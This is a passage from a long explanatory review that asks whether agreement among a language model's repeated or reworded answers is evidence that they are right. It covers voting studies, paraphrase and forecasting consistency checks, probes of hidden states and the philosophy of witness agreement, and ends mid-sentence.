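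The comparison of identical models with reasoning on and off used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. With reasoning on, they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Like AIME and MATH-500, AMC is a set of mathematics problems with free answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with up to ten options. The table gives the average collision index:

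| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten. The measured values are far higher in both modes, so the assumption that errors scatter is false for the multiple-choice sets, even without reasoning. It is much closer to true for AIME.

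The index rose by a median of 0.133 with reasoning on. Because reasoning might leave a different and harder set of problems unsolved, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two wrong samples. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.124.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A vote is likely to fail on these problems. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on, though still far better than chance (for the 8B model on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning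 and 0.952 without).

### What high agreement is worth

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examines how often high-agreement answers are false for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, using 265,000 samples that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. They asked each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. The positive correlations between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 (Spearman rank correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

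The lowest value came from the largest model, gpt-4.1, on GPQA. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate.

The student data is limited because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. A later rerun on 48 questions held the prompt and model versions constant. The larger model again had higher average agreement (0.89 against 0.82), but both models were right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for the larger model. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so a few of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

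Bayes' rule turns such figures into likelihood ratios. On GPQA, gpt-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time, which gives prior odds of 48:52, or 0.92. Among its high-agreement answers, 52% were right, which gives odds of 52:48, or 1.08. The likelihood ratio is 1.08/0.92, or about 1.2, so high agreement was almost no evidence in this case that an answer was right.

The same calculation works for other published results. The Claude figures below come from a smaller check in the same audit, with 48 questions and ten samples each. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives figures for two small models, with 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Its consistency score mostly compares answers across altered versions of a question,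 so it measures a somewhat different kind of agreement. "High" means at least 75% agreement for the two small models and at least 80%, or a score of 0.8, for the others.

| Model | Questions | False, all answers | False, high agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, written reasoning | GPQA | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA | 42% | 36% | 1.3 |
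| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 37% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 63% | 47% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA | 69% | 71% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |

Llama-3-8B was close to guessing on these questions and had only 35 high-agreement answers, so its ratio could easily be above 1. For the other models, agreement was weak evidence of truth. It was much stronger evidence for Apple's on-device model, which had a ratio of about 6.5 on easier questions.

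The likelihood ratio in the finance row is close to gpt-4.1's on GPQA, yet only 6% of the high-agreement finance answers were false, compared with 48% on GPQA. Most of that difference comes from the prior, since the two models were right on 91% of the finance items overall.

Disagreement was more informative. In the finance data, wrong answers were about 5.3 times as likely as right ones to have a low consistency score, and a third of low-scoring answers were false. But 60% of all errors were among the high-scoring answers, because nearly nine in ten answers scored high. Checking only the low-scoring answers would find errors efficiently but miss most of them.

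### Models from late 2026

The closest test on recent models is in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions, all at a low reasoning setting. Each model answered every question eight times, with the options in different orders. When a model chose the same option all eight times, it was wrong 17.8% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the model.

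GPT-6.1-sol was unanimous on 80.9% of the questions and right on 78.5% of those. Its overall accuracy was therefore at least 63.5%, and at most about 72%, the best score among the six models. These limits put its likelihood ratio between roughly 1.4 and 2.1, in the same range as most of the older models in the table. Higher reasoning settings might give a different result.

Error rates were lower on another task. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered each of 93 items from contracts twelve times. When all twelve answers matched, Claude Sonnet was wrong on 6 of 76 items (8%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 11 of 77 (14%).

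No published test yet appears to measure how often the strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, repeat the same wrong answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sampled such models six times per prompt on elementary tasks, and the top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. But its measures track how often right answers repeat, so a model that repeats one wrong answer gets the same score as one that gives several different wrong answers.

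### Where repeated errors come from

Some consistent errors look like popular misconceptions that entered the training text. One model always answered that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. The correct answer is magnesium, but Tan and colleagues found the aluminium claim on blogs. In another case, the model seems to have confused related concepts. It always gave "new moon" instead of "full moon" for the phase when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. These are individual examples, and establishing the cause would require access to the training data.

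In reasoning problems, a plausible but wrong shortcut can have the same effect. If most samples left out the last 15 miles of the cyclist's ride, most would give 40 as the answer.

The position of the options can also produce stable false answers to multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a control that presented 48 GPQA questions with their options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Shuffling also lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions that drop could be partly due to chance.

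Position effects can be large even in models that almost always repeat their answers. Song and colleagues tested twelve models that assign probabilities directly to the listed options instead of writing an answer. Over eight identical requests, these models chose the same option every time on 92% to 100% of questions. When the order of the options changed, they got 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly wrong.

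Training after pretraining may also narrow a model's output. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* suggests that rewarding answers people prefer can concentrate probability on one answer without making it more likely to be true. That would fit the high agreement of gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the audit did not test it. In Althoubi's experiment, the parameters were the same in both modes, so writing out the reasoning must itself have narrowed the answers. Option position cannot explain the whole effect, which also appeared on problems without options.

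This does not explain the failures in small models. Bahuguna studied models without a reasoning mode and says no known mechanism explains why agreement and accuracy are only weakly linked in these models.

Independent samples can agree on a false answer simply because the model favours that answer to the question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used separate runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer to each question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement seen in real wrong majorities. For the gpt-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, and differences between the students' runs could account for the rest.

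### Asking the same model for more

Voting amplifies whatever answer a model favours, so it can lower accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most ten percentage points, while some other questions gained more than 60.

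When a majority vote is wrong, the right answer often appears in none of the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took majority votes over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the samples included the right answer in 43% of cases.

Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses and changed the vote only if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. New reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. Running programs that the model wrote for the problem worked better, correcting 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introducing 0.67. Requiring six matching programs corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

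Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, a total of 280 combinations, and none beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote almost always picked the same answer as the plain one, perhaps because dissenting samples look as confident as the rest. In Bahuguna's data, when a Qwen2.5-7B sample contradicted the majority, the model still typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the nearest alternative, apparently because its reasoning had settled the choice before it wrote the letter.

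A signal can rank answers almost perfectly without improving any of them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B, using agreement across reworded prompts to decide when to replace an answer. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.990, but every final outcome was the same as with a single sample, and the method used more than four times as many model calls. Users can rely on such a score to decide which answers to withhold, but they need a better source of answers to correct them.

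### Are more consistent models safer?

The evidence so far compares answers from the same model. Someone choosing between models might prefer the more consistent one, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether that is wise. It measures consistency by whether a model accepts its own work, rather than whether it repeats an answer. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the edited question. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts.

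They then compared the models' consistency with their tendency to reproduce medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for scores on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models made more of these mistakes. A consistency score higher by 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake (an estimated coefficient of 1.116 on the log-odds scale). The result was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.036) when they accounted for results from the same model being related.

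Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so the model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict how prone it was to mistakes about that concept.

The comparison therefore rests on only ten models, and any other difference between them could explain the association. For example, a model that tends to approve whatever it is shown would score as consistent and might also accept incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from consistency. The association also weakened substantially when they removed a single test, which checks whether a model endorses a correct answer backed by incomplete reasoning. The study gives a buyer good reason not to treat consistency as a safety rating, but it is weak evidence that consistency itself makes a model more dangerous.

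## Agreement across paraphrases and related questions

The historian used the same wording, $x$, in all twenty conversations, so the answers she got are samples from one distribution, $P(a \mid x)$. A reworded question $x'$ has its own distribution, and its most likely answer may be a different year, which she could not discover by repeating $x$. Rewording can expose answers that depend on phrasing, such as a year that one particular phrase tends to call up. It can miss errors about the subject itself. For example, if the model learned the wrong year from a local website, it may answer 1964 however she words the question.

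### Rewording and cross-examination

A model is consistent across paraphrases if it gives the same answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built a test of this called ParaRel, which has 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases for 38 relations. Two of them might read "The capital of France is ___" and "France has its capital in ___". *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel measures consistency only for relations with a single correct answer, so two different completions cannot both be right. All the models Elazar and colleagues tested had poor consistency, though it varied widely between relations.

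Later work separated the effect of wording from the effect of chance. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target common misconceptions. They compared each model's answers to four paraphrases of a question with its answers to a single wording at different temperatures. For all eight models, answers agreed less across paraphrases than across temperatures. The most consistent model, a version of GPT-3, had an average agreement score of 53.9 across paraphrases and 82.1 across temperatures.

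Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, wording each question in different ways. On 12.5% of questions, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 0.2 between wordings. They also asked the models identical questions four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of such large gaps. A model that gives the same answer every time a question is repeated may therefore still change its answer when the question is reworded.

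Raj and colleagues also concluded that consistency and accuracy do not appear to be correlated. But they compared only eight models, most of them small by current standards, and used questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods, where a link between consistency and accuracy should be weakest.

A more thorough test is to question the model about other things that would have to be true if its answer were true. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed this idea from the cross-examination of witnesses. One language model, the examiner, generates questions about a claim made by another. It follows up on the replies for up to five rounds, then labels the claim correct or incorrect. In their example, the claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, the model that made the claim replied that Roman emperors did not commonly wear beards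 and that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one, and the examiner labeled the claim incorrect.

When ChatGPT examined its own claims on trivia questions, it rejected 71.6% of the false ones, and 82.8% of its rejections were justified. Simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 17.9% of the false claims. About 77% of the claims were true to begin with, so out of 1,000 claims the examiner would reject about 163 of the 228 false ones and 34 of the 772 true ones. Of the 803 it accepted, about 65 would be false. Surviving the examination multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 3.4. (Not all of this comes from consistency, since the examiner can also draw on its own knowledge when it rules.)

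### What a contradiction proves

Fluri and colleagues stated the logic of such tests in general form. Take questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with unknown true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A consistency check consists of a relation $R$ among the questions and a relation $S$ among the answers such that

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

For instance, if $x_2$ is the negation of $x_1$, exactly one of the true answers is "yes". If the questions satisfy $R$ but the model's answers violate $S$, at least one of those answers is false, because the true answers satisfy $S$. Anyone can establish this without knowing any $y_i$, but it does not show which answer is false. If the historian gets one answer that the station closed in 1964 and another that a passenger train stopped there in 1965, she knows only that at least one of them is false.

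A lack of contradictions does not prove that a model's answers are true. Suppose the station really closed in 1966, but the model answers every question as though it had closed in 1964. It will answer that no trains stopped there in 1965 and that the line was open in 1963, and none of its answers will conflict. No set of consistency checks can rule out this kind of error, because true answers must pass a sound check in every possible situation. A model that answers as though some other possible situation were the actual one will therefore pass every check.

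Contradictions between a model's answers put a lower bound on its error rate. Suppose the historian asks the model 100 separate pairs of related questions and finds 12 contradictory pairs. At least 12 of the 200 answers are then false, so the error rate on those questions is at least 6%. To certify that the answers are true, she would need an upper bound on the error rate. Finding no contradictions wouldn't give her a useful one, because all 200 answers could still be false.

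A pass can still be evidence. Let $A$ be the claim that all the answers in a set are true. True answers always pass a sound check, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg A)} = \frac{1}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg A)}$$

A pass multiplies the odds of $A$ by a factor that is never below 1 and is large only if sets that contain a false answer usually fail. If they pass 60% of the time, the factor is 1.67. How often they pass depends on the model and the check, and has to be measured.

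Chess programs show that a very strong system can rarely fail such checks and still make serious errors. Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues applied such changes to 200,000 positions and found that Leela's rating moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In each of these cases, at least one of the two ratings was badly wrong. Making Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

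They found a starker contradiction in bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record. We can see that these pairs of decisions make no sense without knowing which decisions were right.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Forecasts are a natural use for these checks, because nobody can look up the outcome yet. The laws of probability supply the relations. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it two tickets at 60 cents, each paying a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, into a measure of inconsistency. For forecasts $p$ of an event and $q$ of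 its negation, their version is

$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

This measure is 0 when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of such question pairs drawn from forecasting websites.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applied ten checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy once the outcomes were known. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

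| Check | Forecasting websites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "$A$ and $B$" within the limits set by $A$ and $B$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "$A$ or $B$" within the limits set by $A$ and $B$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

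The check on conditional probabilities correlated well with the Brier score on both sets of questions, so its result is unlikely to be luck. Paraphrase and negation checks correlated much less strongly on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%. They also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38), though less than the best consistency checks did.

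These correlations can help in choosing between forecasters, but they are little help in judging whether a given forecast is right. They also don't imply that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested that by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. As they point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

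A test on newer models found a stronger correlation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833, which allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Buying a third of a unit of each narrow bet and selling a third of a unit of the wide one guarantees a profit of 0.011. Across the fifteen models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, and its rank correlation with the Brier score was 0.91.

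Some of that correlation could come from memorization. Several of the models were trained on data from after the days in question, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate. The Brier scores also ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so large differences in coherence corresponded to small differences in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is not the same as accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

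Their more detailed experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models. It gave the same probability in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, so its remaining incoherence was not mainly noise. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the incoherence. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in a single request, the incoherence almost vanished. Asking related questions in one conversation is therefore a much weaker test than asking them separately, because the model can fit each answer to the others.

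Other evaluations used easier checks and found fewer problems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple relations among the outcomes of a single event, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000. Training can also improve results on some checks and worsen them on others. After reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, a small model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) violated most rules less than before but became less consistent under negation.

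Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* why repairing a contradiction may not make forecasts more accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and the change makes it wrong.

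They tried several repairs on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to news searches:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| A model trained to reconcile forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

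Making forecasts completely consistent improved accuracy slightly with one method and reduced it with another. Averaging repeated forecasts improved accuracy more, though it left about half the consistency violations. The most accurate method also left some contradictions, and its gain shrank to 2.7% when Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning. That reasoning can help settle which of two conflicting forecasts has better support, which cannot be determined from the numbers alone. This method also learned from questions with known outcomes, so it did not rely on consistency alone.

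### Ten ways of altering a question

The financial data in the previous section come from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, by Zhang and colleagues, which gives the most detailed count so far of false answers among those that stay the same when the prompt is altered. The paper uses 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets consist of multiple-choice questions for professional exams: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and the exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables and takes free-form answers.

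They altered each question in up to ten ways. They reordered the answer options, relabelled them, reworded the wrong ones, or paraphrased the question. They also added true context or irrelevant distractions, translated the question, negated it, swapped symmetric conditions in it, or repeated it with different instructions for reasoning. Negating a question changes its correct answer, so the scoring had to allow for that. One language model wrote three variants for each kind of alteration, a second checked them, and GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered them along with the original.

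For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score of the resulting $n$ answers is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log n}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. With four answers, a score of 1 means that all agree, and three against one gives only 0.59. The study's threshold of 0.8 therefore amounts to requiring unanimity. Each observation combines one question, one kind of alteration and one test configuration, and counts as right or wrong according to the model's answer to the original question. There were 23,170 of them:

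| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The likelihood ratios for truth follow from the columns:

$$\text{consistent: } \frac{19{,}579/21{,}156}{1{,}213/2{,}014} \approx 1.5 \qquad \text{inconsistent: } \frac{1{,}577/21{,}156}{801/2{,}014} \approx 0.19$$

The odds that an answer is right are about 10.5 to 1 before checking its consistency. They rise to 16 to 1 if the answer is consistent and fall to about 2 to 1 if it is not.

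Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, though 60% of the errors still pass the filter. That share was 48% on the first level of the analyst exam, 58% on the second, 60% on the technicians' exam and 83% on FinQA. The FinQA share is high for free-form calculations, given that mistakes in competition mathematics are largely scattered. Perhaps a model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table does so in every version of the question.

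Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors do not depend on the choice of threshold, since the share of observations that are consistent but wrong falls only from 7.2% to 5.05% as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, and levels off at 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, the leveling off is largely a result of the scoring, because a set of four answers cannot score between 0.59 and 1, and moving the threshold within that range changes nothing. A stricter threshold still would not remove the errors, because the threshold already requires all four answers to agree.

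The effective sample is also smaller than 23,170, because the observations come from at most 800 distinct questions. Each question contributes about 29 observations on average, so a single question that a model misunderstands can add many wrong answers. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, if observations from the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would be worth about 1,500 independent observations. The likelihood ratios are still reasonable estimates, but the study's significance tests treat the observations as independent and so overstate the certainty.

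### Looking for truth inside the model

All the checks so far compare a model's written answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for consistency in a model's hidden states instead. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may write a falsehood even if it represents the truth internally. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expected few other features inside a model to have this structure. If so, one could find the model's representation of truth by searching for that structure, without labelled answers.

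Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions. It turns each question $q_i$ into a pair of texts, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No", and records the model's hidden states for both. Subtracting the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and likewise for "No", largely removes the trace of the final word. A simple probe then maps each hidden state to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. The search adjusts the probe to minimize

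$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term penalizes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0.

The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, while the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%. Probes trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered examples before the questions. For UnifiedQA, the model most affected, the written answers' accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain correct information that the output lacks.

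It is much weaker evidence that consistency is what located the information. The loss does not even distinguish truth from falsehood: if a probe satisfies both terms perfectly, so does one that gives the opposite answer to every question. (In their tests Burns and colleagues simply took whichever of the two labellings was more accurate.) Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by

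$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The first term of the loss becomes $[h(q_i) - h(q_i)]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is $h(q_i)$. For $n$ questions there are $2^n$ such rules, and only one gives the true answer to every question. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that, for a slightly corrected loss, replacing both $p(x_i^+)$ and $p(x_i^-)$ with one minus their values on any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged.

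The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a simple probe can compute them from the hidden states or that the search would find them. For example, a rule about even numbers of letters may not be clearly represented inside the model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many runs, contrast-consistent search instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

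A more realistic test inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice into each prompt. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review, though the researchers note that they may have detected only whether her opinion matched the proposed answer. Probes trained on labelled answers worked well throughout the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right information, but the consistency criterion provided no basis for selecting it. Predictions from contrast-consistent search also closely matched those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use negation. The consistency requirement therefore seems to have contributed little to the original success.

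More consistency checks could eliminate more false candidates, including arbitrary rules such as "Banana" against "Shed", because these rules need not respect the logical relations between questions. But Farquhar and colleagues expect representations of what particular groups believe to survive. Representing these beliefs helps a language model predict text written by many people, and a group's beliefs can fit together well without being true.

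Later work has improved the method without solving this problem. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced the search with a calculation that has an exact solution, which gives similar accuracy and does not depend on a random starting point. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested contrast-consistent search and other label-free methods on text in which features such as political leaning or toxicity stood out. Most of the methods found the most prominent feature, whatever the prompt asked about. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) also notes that these probes assume the wanted feature is the most prominent difference within each pair. A different label-free method, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025),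 did no better than guessing when the hidden criterion was a preference for poems that mention the sun.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a model's hidden states to measure how well one belief holds up alongside the others. Their probes learn from labelled statements to estimate how strongly the model supports a statement $P$, both alone and given another statement $x$. The stability of $P$ is the share of the statements the model does not reject for which

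$$\Pr(P \mid x) > t$$

where $t$ is the lowest level of support among the statements the model believes. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Oslo less stable.

Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with equal support across twelve models and three subjects, then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the model-subject combinations. Stability therefore helps predict which answers a model will abandon under pressure. Its definition doesn't depend on whether $P$ is true, so a false belief that fits the model's other beliefs can be as stable as a true one.

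## Whether agreement among witnesses makes a claim more probable

Philosophers debated the value of agreement as evidence long before language models existed, mostly using courtroom examples. People tend to believe a story when several witnesses tell it, even if none of them is very trustworthy. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why this can be reasonable, and later philosophers worked out when it is not.

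### Lewis's argument

Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He assumed that each witness's report alone makes the claim at least slightly more probable, that the witnesses don't influence one another, and that a false witness could have told any of very many stories. If so, false witnesses would hardly ever agree by accident, and the story's truth is then by far the best explanation of their agreement, even if the story was improbable to begin with.

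Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. (The case comes from Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*.) Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, the probability is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, and each independent witness who names Smith multiplies the odds of his guilt by 9:

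$$\frac{1}{9} \;\to\; 1 \;\to\; 9 \;\to\; 81$$

One witness raises the probability that Smith did it from 0.1 to 0.5, two raise it to 0.9, and three to about 0.99. These witnesses are wrong half the time, but they provide strong evidence because their errors are spread over nine other people. If there were only two suspects, the same witnesses would provide no evidence about who did it.

Witnesses who name the culprit only 10% of the time are no better than chance. They name Smith with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of his guilt stays at 0.1 no matter how many of them name him.

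Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argued that the right notion of independence here is conditional independence. Let $A$ be the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two reports of it. Then

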